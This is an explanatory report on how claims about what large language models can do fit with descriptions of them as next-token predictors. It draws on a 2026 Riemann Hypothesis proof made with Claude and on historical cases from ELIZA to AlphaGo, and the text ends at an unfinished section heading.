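# How capability claims about language models are reconciled with descriptions of their mechanisms

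## What is claimed and what is described

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are products built around such models. People make two kinds of statement about these systems. A capability claim is a statement that a system can do a task to a stated standard, such as answering scientific questions at expert level. A mechanism description is an account of how engineers trained the system, how it produces output or what it computes internally. The most common mechanism description is that a language model is a next-token predictor, which means that it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Many people find it hard to believe both the capability claims and this description.

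In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) wrote that current models are next-token predictors at the level of mechanism. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He said he had found the proof working with Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a computer checks every step. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof is correct. It did not establish how much of the work Claude did.

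The description is accurate and the proof is correct. Whether the two conflict depends on what each statement means, and the technical statement is more precise.

### Tokens, the loss and the loop

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. The training program then looks up the token that the text really contains there and computes a penalty, the loss. Over n tokens the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token:

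L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(actual token | all tokens before it)

Suppose a model is scored on the last three tokens of "The kettle is very hot", where each word is one token. If it gives "is" a probability of 0.5, "very" 0.1 and "hot" 0.8, the penalties are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 1.07. Most of the loss comes from "very", which the model gave a low probability. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that lowers the loss. If the adjustment raises the probability of "very" to 0.2 and leaves the other two unchanged, the loss falls to 0.84. The loss would be zero if the model gave every actual token a probability of 1, but real text is never predictable enough for that.

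The formula does not specify how the model should arrive at its probabilities. A model may lower its loss on a page of worked sums by memorising the page or by learning to add, and the same probabilities give the same loss either way. Lin describes the result of pretraining as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context, rather than a table of stock completions.

To produce text, software runs the trained model in a loop. The model reads the text so far and returns a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end or reaches a limit. The rule for picking tokens is separate from the model. "Greedy" decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature sharpens or flattens them.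 If "hot" has a probability of 0.8 and "old" has 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 squares both and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises "hot" to about 0.94. With sampling, a model can give different answers to the same question, so a single striking answer, good or bad, is one draw from a distribution.

A model fresh from pretraining continues the text it is given, even if that text is a question. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* demonstrates this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Given the words "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the sentence with invented details about a politician's career. GPT-2 is small and weak by current standards, as the article notes, so the invented details may be due as much to its size as to its training. But the failure to treat the words as a question is typical of models that have only been pretrained.

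Developers change this behaviour in post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests with good responses, and it usually keeps the next-token loss and changes only the text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole response, and a person, another model or a program scores it. The training program then makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from something a program can check, such as a correct answer or code that passes tests. All of these methods alter the same weights that pretraining set. Lin stresses this to counter the common idea that post-training is a removable filter over an untouched core.

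Chains of thought and tools also extend what a finished product can do. A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. Because the loop feeds every token back in, the model can use a result it wrote a thousand tokens earlier. Tools work through the same loop. Software outside the model, called a harness, reads certain outputs as commands, runs a search or a calculation, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The effect can be large even with no change to the weights. Lin cites FreshQA, a test of factual questions, on which adding retrieved documents to the prompt improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent relative to its accuracy without them.

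### Three senses of "next-token predictor"

The phrase has at least three meanings. It can describe the training objective, which was to predict the next token. It can describe the output procedure, in which the system writes one token at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. Or it can be a claim about the computation the system learned: that it picked up only surface statistics of word order, with no intermediate results, no plan and no representation of the subject. A few simple systems show that each can be true without the others.

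| System | Objective: trained to predict the next token | Output: writes one token at a time | Computation: only surface statistics of word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table of word pairs, counted from real text, that generates sentences | yes | yes | yes |
| The same table, used only to flag unlikely words in an essay | yes | no | yes |
| A table of word pairs that someone invents by hand, used to generate sentences | no | yes | yes |
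| A network pretrained on worked sums, if it learns to add | yes | yes | no |
| A network trained by reward alone to write out sums, if it learns to add | no | yes | no |
| Claude or ChatGPT | in part | yes | disputed |

The first and fourth rows matter most for the argument. A table of word pairs and a network that adds can have the same objective and output procedure but compute quite different things. Determining what a model computes therefore requires other evidence, from its behaviour or its internals.

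The entry is "in part" because after reinforcement learning the model still returns probabilities, but they are no longer simply estimates of what some existing text says next. They are now tendencies to write one thing or another, shaped by which whole responses earned a reward. "Predictor" still fits the format of the output, but it fits the purpose of the training less well.

People who disagree about whether language models are next-token predictors are often talking about different things. An article in The Argument maintains that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are not "simply next-token predictors", because training such a predictor is only the first step in making them. A reader replied beneath the article that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production. The article is about the training objective, while the reader is mostly talking about how models produce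 output, and both are right in those senses. But they also disagree about where the models' abilities come from. The article credits almost all of the models' intelligent behaviour to the work done after pretraining, while the reader holds that almost all of the information was there before that work began. Clarifying the terms won't settle this factual disagreement, but experiments can provide evidence about it.

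A single sentence can also shift between senses. The article quotes the journalist Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote in *The Atlantic* in June 2025 that language models produce writing "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. "Statistically informed guesses" fairly describes the output procedure, but "not by thinking" is a claim about the computation, and the output procedure isn't evidence for or against it.

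The word "just" has a similar effect. Adding it to "Claude is a next-token predictor" implies that the description is complete, or that nothing it leaves out matters, and listeners usually also infer that there are things Claude cannot do. Some philosophers use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a system lacks an ability because it can be described simply. Lin holds that the description is accurate but becomes misleading when people take it for a full account of the system.

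### What a capability claim contains

Capability claims about language models are often no more exact than descriptions of the models' mechanisms. A usable claim includes the task, the standard of success, the human comparison and the conditions.

Lin reports a claim that has all four. PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads scientific papers, answered questions from LitQA2, a test on the research literature (the task). It reached a precision of 85.2 per cent (the standard), against 73.8 per cent for PhD-level experts (the comparison). The experts had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions, and PaperQA2 had its retrieval software (the conditions). The standard still needs careful reading, because precision is the share of correct answers among the questions attempted, and a system can raise it by declining the hard ones.

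The claim that GPT-4 improves diagnosis means little unless it specifies who used the model and how, because these conditions can change the result. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. A later trial used the same cases but had the doctor and the model make separate assessments before the model combined them. Doctors then scored 82 to 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with conventional resources.

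People use "expert level" and "superhuman" loosely. In this report, "expert level" means that a system does about as well as qualified practitioners on the same task under comparable conditions, and "superhuman" means that it does better than the best humans. PaperQA2 beat the average of a group of experts, which supports calling it expert level. The averages alone cannot show that it is superhuman, since some experts in the group may have outscored it. Both terms apply to a particular task, so a system can be superhuman at one task, as a pocket calculator is at long division, without being superhuman at others.

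Of these four parts, the conditions are the weakest for the Riemann proof. The task and the standard are very clear, and the human comparison is with the 167 years in which nobody had proved the conjecture. But Alpöge, a mathematician, worked with the model for months, and according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the announcement did not identify the version of Claude. The claim that Alpöge and Claude proved the conjecture together is well supported, but it is different from the claim that Claude can prove such things, which is about the model without the mathematician.

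Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to text it has seen, so a contaminated test may measure memory instead of skill. Searching the training data for the exact wording of the questions misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders often cannot search the data at all. Testers can instead write new questions after training has ended. Open problems offer stronger protection against copied answers. Claude had no accepted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to copy, though it could draw on a large literature of partial ideas.

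### Six responses to the conflict

Observers who face an impressive result from a language model and a deflating description of its mechanism tend to respond in one or more of six ways. The categories and their labels are this report's, not those of the people discussed below.

1. Dispute the result: Jennifer Nielsen, who says she is a graduate student in physics, claimed that Alpöge's code does not prove the hypothesis, as Singal recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*.
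2. Narrow its scope: Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the proof amazing and denies that it means artificial general intelligence has arrived.
3. Credit another part of the system: the mathematician Steven Strogatz, whom The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes, compared Alpöge to a skilled jockey on a fast horse.
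4. Revise the description: The Argument's article says that later training has turned chatbots into something other than simple next-token predictors.
5. Deny that the description sets a limit: Lin accepts the description and rejects the inference that the pretraining objective fixes what the finished system can do.
6. Separate performance from understanding: De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof should give humans insight and that the AI proofs have not.

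Nielsen kept to her claim after the Lean and Mathlib communities had used two independent tools to compare the theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis, and had run the proof through several separate checkers. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge had a better-founded complaint about OpenAI's September proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. The team showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, though Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem.

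Narrowing the scope draws the most irritation. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) complains of a "shell game" in which people accept each new feat once it has happened and then name the next one as the real test. The complaint is fair against anyone who changes the test afterwards, but a narrow reading can also be correct. Marcus supports his by arguing that a general intelligence would not have needed a mathematician to guide the whole process, which later events could disprove. His second response thus depends on the third, crediting the human. Alpöge divides the credit a little differently. In the announcement that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he steered the work towards the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

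The sixth response is ambiguous about whose understanding is missing. Harper means the model's, while De Toffoli and Duede mean ours. Mathematicians could resolve De Toffoli and Duede's complaint by studying the proof until they can explain it, but that would not settle whether Claude understood anything.

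## Earlier machines: from ELIZA to AlphaGo

People responded to other machines in most of these ways decades before large language models existed. In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He thought that an observer who has worked out the rules of a machine's behaviour may see no intelligence where a less informed observer does. *Turing’s Three Senses of ‘Emotional’* compares this view of intelligence with the view that an object is red only if it looks red.

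The MIT computer scientist Weizenbaum (1966) described the same change of mind from a programmer's point of view in *ELIZA*. Once someone explains how a program works, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the shelf for curios.

Both remarks are about what people are willing to call intelligent. They leave open whether knowing how a machine works tells you what it can do. To examine that question, we look at what each machine below did, how people described its mechanism, how they reconciled the two, and how well their verdict held up.

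### ELIZA

Weizenbaum's program ELIZA held typed conversations in English. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he intended it as a platform for research into human-machine conversation, although people now remember it as the first chatbot. Its best-known script, or set of rules, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects the patient's statements back.

ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords. It took the highest-ranked keyword, split the sentence using a template attached to that keyword, and put some of the pieces into a stock phrase. "It seems that you hate me" fits a template of any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". ELIZA kept the piece between "you" and "me" and printed "What makes you think I hate you". It could process "It seems that you bore me" the same way, because it didn't use the meaning of "hate". If a sentence had no keyword, ELIZA printed something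 like "Please go on" or went back to a phrase it had stored earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords.

Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*, users still felt close to the program after he had explained how it worked. His secretary, who had watched him build it over many months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Such reactions gave the ELIZA effect its name, which refers to the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has.

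Weizenbaum argued that the users supplied the understanding themselves. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum chose the role of a therapist for the script because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. The sociologist Sherry Turkle later found that many users also protected the illusion by avoiding questions they knew would confuse the program.

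Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what he is told, not whether he can keep a conversation going. ELIZA could not pass this test because it discarded nearly all of its input. If a man said he was unmarried and later talked about his wife, it could not detect the contradiction.

His verdict has held up well. The description of ELIZA's mechanism settled the matter because it was complete. Anyone with the script and a pencil could work out what ELIZA would print in reply to any sentence. "Next-token predictor" is a much less complete description, since it leaves out the rules the model learned.

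The evidence about ELIZA's users is weaker than the story's fame suggests. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper doesn't report how many people the program fooled, or for how long. The well-known sample conversation differs between versions, and according to *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, he probably assembled it from several conversations. ELIZA shows that people can badly overestimate a simple program, but not how often they do.

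### Dreyfus and Mac Hack

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Dreyfus (1965) compared these predictions with the results up to then. A chess program Simon had written with two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and Dreyfus wrote that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess."

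Hubert Dreyfus thought chess programs fell short of human players because of how they worked. The programs searched through possible moves, using rules of thumb to limit the search. He held that people rely on forms of thought that digital programs leave out, such as "fringe consciousness", a background awareness that draws a player's attention to the part of the board that matters. If he was right, better rules of thumb would not close the gap.

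Two years later Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, to the enjoyment of Greenblatt's colleagues. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, noted that the machine had won "effortlessly" while Dreyfus had a paper in press. The New York Review of Books later found the defeat more interesting than the ten-year-old's victory, and said Dreyfus had admitted it "a trifle gracelessly".

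*The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) points out that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, so his loss showed only that a program could now beat a weak player. Papert separated three of Dreyfus's claims: that computers have some limit in principle, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit lay only a little beyond what programs could already do. Mac Hack's win is evidence against the second and third claims, but hardly any against the first. Later accounts have also made what Dreyfus said sound stronger. In *MacHack Attack* he asserts that no program could beat a ten-year-old at chess, whereas his 1965 paper describes an actual game that a ten-year-old won.

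Papert's objections to Dreyfus's reasoning have lasted better than the joke about the chess game. He argued that we can learn little from how it feels to play chess about how our brains do it, and nothing about how a machine must. He also objected that Dreyfus tended to treat the failure of one method as proof that no method would work. Dreyfus, he said, drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of their first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

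Dreyfus was right that Simon's timetable was far too optimistic. But the computer that beat the world chess champion, thirty years after Simon's deadline, won largely by searching, the method Dreyfus had thought inadequate.

### Deep Blue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in February 1996. An improved version beat him over six games in May 1997. It examined about 200 million move sequences a second, which people generally called "brute force". In *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story on the 1996 match carried by The Spokesman-Review, Simon pointed out that Deep Blue also evaluated positions and discarded useless lines without following them to the end, and he was willing to call that thinking.

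The philosopher John Searle called chess mathematically trivial, since both players can see everything and every position has a best move, and he compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had once ranked chess with music as a creative pursuit, but he later said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist McDermott (1997) replied to commentators who said that Deep Blue understood nothing because it only searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must explain it by smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent. Each operation of a neuron is as blind as a step in Deep Blue's search, so if blind steps ruled out intelligence, they would rule it out in people too.

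He also asked how anyone knows what a grandmaster's brain does. Much of a grandmaster's skill might come from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. When the right one "just occurs" to the player, we call it insight. If a computer did the same, we could watch it check all 10,000, and we would call it a trick.

McDermott ended by comparing the denial that Deep Blue thinks about chess to the claim that an aeroplane doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings. A year earlier, Hofstadter had used nearly the same image for a nearly opposite purpose, arguing that one can play chess without thinking deeply, just as one can fly without flapping. The image fits both arguments because it assumes an answer to the question they disagree about, which is whether "thinking" is a word for a result, as "flying" is. McDermott is right if it is, and Hofstadter is right if it is a word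 for a particular process. Neither reading makes Deep Blue any worse at chess, and people who judged its chess by its mechanism were wrong. *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, a 1997 mailing-list discussion, quotes a description in which an IBM researcher remarks that there was "no psychology at work" in the machine. The description adds that the machine reacts and doesn't think, and that Kasparov saw this as his advantage.

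The sceptics were right on the larger question of whether Deep Blue was intelligent. McDermott himself agreed that it was unintelligent, or at most "a little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. Nothing later overturned that judgement, and Marcus used Deep Blue as a comparison again in 2026. The judgement was based on the narrow range of things Deep Blue could do, which anyone could check without deciding whether searching counts as thinking.

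McDermott's argument has held up better than his forecasts. He expected no big breakthroughs soon, and he described neural networks, which engineers later used to build language models, as one of several techniques that worked some of the time. The year before the 1997 match, he had told his students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans.

### Shannon, Chomsky and Norvig

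Today's language models descend directly from statistical language processing, and the dispute over that approach began before ELIZA. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used a book to produce imitation English, doing by hand what the table of word pairs in the previous section does. He picked a word at random, opened the book at another page, read until he found the same word, and wrote down the word that followed it. Then he repeated the process with the new word. The result reads smoothly for three or four words at a time but makes no sense as a whole.

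In 1951 Shannon had people do the predicting instead. A volunteer guessed a hidden passage letter by letter and learned the right answer after each guess. In one passage of 129 letters, the first guess was right 89 times. Shannon estimated from a longer version of the test that English carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter when the guesser can see the previous 100 letters. The figure would be 4.75 if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. In the terms of the previous section, he was estimating the lowest loss that any predictor of English could reach, using base-2 logarithms and letters instead of tokens.

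Shannon's best next-letter predictors were people, who used what they knew of spelling, grammar and the subject of the passage. Understanding therefore helps with predicting text, but a table of word pairs can also predict text without it. So the fact that a system predicts text can't show whether it understands anything.

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1957 that statistics of this kind miss what speakers know about their language. His examples were "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order. He argued that because neither had presumably ever occurred in English, a statistical model would treat both as equally remote from English, although any speaker can tell that only the first is grammatical. He also argued mathematically that a system with a fixed number of states can't keep track of all the clauses that English allows. Clauses can be nested inside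 one another without limit, so an "if" can be separated from its "then" by a long stretch of other clauses.

By 2011, search engines, speech recognition and machine translation used statistical methods. At an MIT symposium that year, Chomsky criticised researchers who use such methods to mimic behaviour without trying to understand it. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied in an essay. He pointed out that a fairly simple statistical model, which sorts words into classes and so can generalise to word pairs absent from its training data, makes "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times more probable than the same words in reverse order. He agreed that people don't speak by consulting tables of word sequences, and that commercial success doesn't by itself make good science.

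The exchange contains two separate disputes. Chomsky's example is a valid objection to a table that only counts the word pairs it has seen, but not to models that generalise, so it was too strong as a limit on statistical methods in general. His complaint that such models don't explain human language is about what linguistics is for, and no level of performance could answer it. Critics who later called language models "stochastic parrots" took up both arguments. Engineers have repeatedly disproved the inference that a statistical method can't do useful work with language because people don't use one. McDermott mocked this inference in 1997 with an imaginary critic who says that a speech recogniser can't be recognising words as he does, because he has never heard of a hidden Markov model. The critic's argument fails because nobody knows by introspection how they recognise a word.

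### Watson

In February 2011 IBM's computer Watson beat two former champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. One of them, Ken Jennings, wrote beneath his final answer that he welcomed "our new computer overlords" (Markoff, 2011, *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*). Watson searched a large store of text for candidate answers, scored the evidence for each, and pressed the buzzer if its confidence in the best one was high enough. Jennings wrote afterwards that his own brain seemed to do more or less the same thing.

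Searle disagreed in a Wall Street Journal article headed "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'", which the blog post *Just FYI* quotes at length. He imagined himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rule book. By following the rules, he returns answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer has nothing that he lacks in the room, so Watson understands nothing.

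The argument applies to every possible computer program. Its conclusion would be the same whether Watson lost every game or answered every clue, so it can't be used to predict Watson's mistakes. A closer look at the mechanism is more helpful. One clue was about a US city whose two largest airports are named after a World War II hero and a World War II battle. Watson answered "Toronto", but the correct answer was Chicago. The New Atlantis (2011) explained that the clue contained no words with a strong and specific link to Chicago, and that anyone who knew about Toronto's airports would know the city isn't in the United States. Watson's confidence was 14 per cent for Toronto and 11 per cent for Chicago, so it was close to guessing. The mistake suggests that Watson weighed associations and treated the category "U.S. Cities" as one more piece of evidence instead of a firm requirement.

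According to Big Think's *Watson Really a Fool*, Watson's builders took care not to claim that it simulated human thought, and the hype came from others. IBM then marketed the Watson name heavily in medicine, had disappointing results, and sold much of its health business in 2022. Those results support the people who doubted that success in a quiz would carry over to other work. They have little bearing on Searle's argument, which would not have changed if the medical products had succeeded.

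### AlphaGo

After the 1996 chess match, the forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested the board game Go. Go has too many possible moves for Deep Blue's kind of search to work well. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

AlphaGo's neural network was first trained on games between strong human players to predict their moves, which it did correctly 57 per cent of the time on positions it had not seen. The network then played against versions of itself, and the training program made the moves that led to wins more likely. A separate network learned to estimate who was winning. During a game, AlphaGo combined these networks with a search through possible continuations, examining thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

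In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move puzzled the professional commentators, and some first thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be strong. DeepMind's team checked the network that had learned from human games and found that it gave a human player about a one in ten thousand chance of choosing that move. AlphaGo had started by imitating people, but reward and search led it to a better move than the one they would likely have played. This was possible because Go has an exact definition of winning.

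People who called the move creative and people who called the program a search engine for Go were describing the same events, and both descriptions are still used. The remark "It only plays Go" has proved less accurate about the method, because in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used a single learning method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Each trained network still played only one game.

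Superhuman Go programs also had odd weaknesses. Researchers found one in KataGo, a strong program that came after AlphaGo, by training another program to attack it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, used this weakness to beat KataGo in 14 out of 15 games, surrounding its stones in a way that it failed to detect. Neither the word "superhuman" nor the list of AlphaGo's training steps would have led anyone to expect this failure.

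### The AI effect and its explanations

Chess and Go lost much of their standing as signs of intelligence once machines played them well. This pattern is called the AI effect, popularly summarized as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". It has at least three proposed explanations, which lead to different predictions.

Many AI researchers say that the critics move the goalposts. Showing this requires knowing the same person's standard before and after a machine met it, and the record contains few such pairs. Hofstadter is one example, but he announced his change of mind and gave a reason for it. After Deep Blue's win, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord proposed that the true test was creativity, such as the ability to write fiction, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*. He moved the goalposts only if he had previously accepted chess as the test. Searle kept the same standard,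 applying the Chinese room argument he published in 1980 to Watson 31 years later. The apparent shift in standards often comes from different people who each had a different test in mind from the start.

Another possibility is that people learned something about the task. Before there were strong chess computers, everyone who could play chess at master level could also hold a conversation and find the way home, so chess skill seemed a reasonable sign of general ability. Chess computers then played well without those other abilities. On this account, people should downgrade a task as a sign of general ability only when the machine that does it can do little else. Deep Blue fits well. ELIZA fits in a slightly different way, because Weizenbaum learned from it that keeping up a conversation is a poor test of understanding. However, the explanation works only for people who check what else the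 machine can do, since someone who downgrades a task without checking hasn't learned anything about it.

Finally, people may be defending a boundary around their profession or around humanity. According to *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, humanity's image of itself as uniquely or supremely intelligent was apparently at stake in Kasparov's match. If this explained most of the effect, the people with the most to lose should have been the harshest critics, but in 1996 they were among the kindest. The Spokesman-Review reported that Kasparov and his computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, both sensed signs of artificial intelligence in a machine for the first time. The scorn came from Searle, who had no chess title to defend. But Kasparov had just won. After he lost the following year, he suggested that human players had helped the machine, so his generosity may have depended on winning.

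The wish to defend a boundary between humans and machines may do more to explain which test comes next. Hofstadter replaced chess with music and literature, which machines could not yet produce well, and said it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer created them at an artistic level. He could dread that result and still be right about what it would mean. Learning best explains the change in views about chess, because the critics' main claim, that Deep Blue could do nothing else, was true.

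### Cases chosen in hindsight

These machines are famous because something memorable happened, usually a surprise win or an irony at a critic's expense. Cases where doubters were right are less memorable. Dreyfus recorded several in 1965. Gelernter had predicted in 1960 that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they did not. Five US government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation over ten years, with little success. Nobody has a full list of such forecasts, so the famous cases don't show that people who doubt machines are usually wrong.

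A single case can still refute a general rule. Deep Blue showed that a program can beat people at chess without playing as they do, and ELIZA showed that a program can keep up a conversation without understanding it. But we can't infer from either case how likely the same is to be true of the next machine, and language models are less like these programs than they may seem. In 1997 anyone could confirm that Deep Blue was narrow by asking it to do something other than play chess. A language model will attempt almost anything it is asked, so a critic who wants to call it narrow too has to show in what way it is.

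## Arguments over whether the description sets a limit

People usually find out what a language model can't do by testing it. Some critics hold that we can know at least one limit beforehand, because the model learned by predicting text. The most careful argument for this view is a thought experiment about an octopus.

### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

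The octopus manages small talk, and when A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can reply with the kind of praise that B usually gives. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller expect the deception to fail at this point, because the octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

In the argument behind the story, Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic form (the sounds or marks) and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. Text contains only the form, and seeing one side of a relation doesn't reveal the other, so they conclude that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". "A priori" makes this a strong claim because it means that no amount of extra text would help.

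One objection is that text may reveal more about meaning than Bender and Koller allow. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the distributional hypothesis, an idea from 1950s linguistics that we can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. Later programs turned words into lists of numbers based on those contexts. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". A defender of Bender and Koller can reply that this recovers only relations between words, just as a map with no place names shows where towns lie relative to one another but not which country they are in.

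The argument also applies only to systems trained on form alone. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner trained on computer code with unit tests could have partial access to meaning if its developers had equipped it to interpret the tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards provides something similar when the reward depends on running the model's code. Many current models also train on images. The argument therefore applies most directly to a model that has only been pretrained on text, and much less clearly to Claude or ChatGPT as people use them.

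The paper also made a prediction about performance that turned out to be wrong. In an appendix, Bender and Koller reported that GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. The same year, OpenAI published results for GPT-3, the next model in the series, which had only been pretrained. Given worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered every problem in a test of adding numbers of up to two digits. A program that always answered 99, the most common sum, would have been right about 1 per cent of the time.

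Someone who accepts the octopus argument can explain this result in two ways. Either GPT-3 learned something about what numbers mean from form alone, or it learned to add without learning any meaning. The second explanation is consistent with the argument, but it removes the link between meaning and performance that made the bear story persuasive. If a system can add without understanding what numbers mean, its lack of understanding doesn't show that it will fail at some other task.

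### What "stochastic parrot" claims

The following year, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, gave the idea its popular name. Most of the paper is about the harms of ever larger models, including their environmental impact and the biases they pick up from training data. The phrase "stochastic parrot", in which "stochastic" means governed by chance, comes from a passage about why readers find the output convincing. The passage describes a language model as a system that uses probabilities to stitch together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, "without any reference to meaning".

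Neither "stochastic parrot" nor "next-token predictor" implies the other, though people often treat them as the same accusation. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that real parrots mimic sounds and don't predict words, and that a system that predicts words might in principle use meanings to do it. "Stochastic parrot" is a claim about the computation, the third sense distinguished at the start of this report, while "next-token predictor", the engineers' phrase, may refer only to the objective or the output.

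Salvaggio (2026), in a close reading of the passage, calls the analogy "increasingly contested" and notes that Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, both published updates on it in 2026. Bender's other statements from that year are mostly about meaning and mind. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she says that language models manipulate only the form of language and that readers supply the rest, because we automatically ask what a writer was trying to convey, even when the text had no such writer. Weizenbaum said something similar about ELIZA's users. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, go further, saying that even the "most flawless execution" of a task we associate with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent.

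If that is right, no achievement could refute the parrot claim, not even a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. But then we can't use the parrot claim to predict achievements either. Bender doesn't always accept this second consequence. In their article, she and Inie also write that human-like language "over-sells a system which is likely to under-deliver", and that is a prediction about performance.

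Her comments in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College are harder to defend. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. On a charitable reading, she meant that nothing in the system guarantees true answers, which is correct. But the comparison is false as a description of how often the models are right. A Magic 8 Ball's answer has no connection with the question, while GPT-3's sums depended on the numbers it was given and PaperQA2's answers about scientific papers depended on what it was asked.

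### Two papers on reasoning

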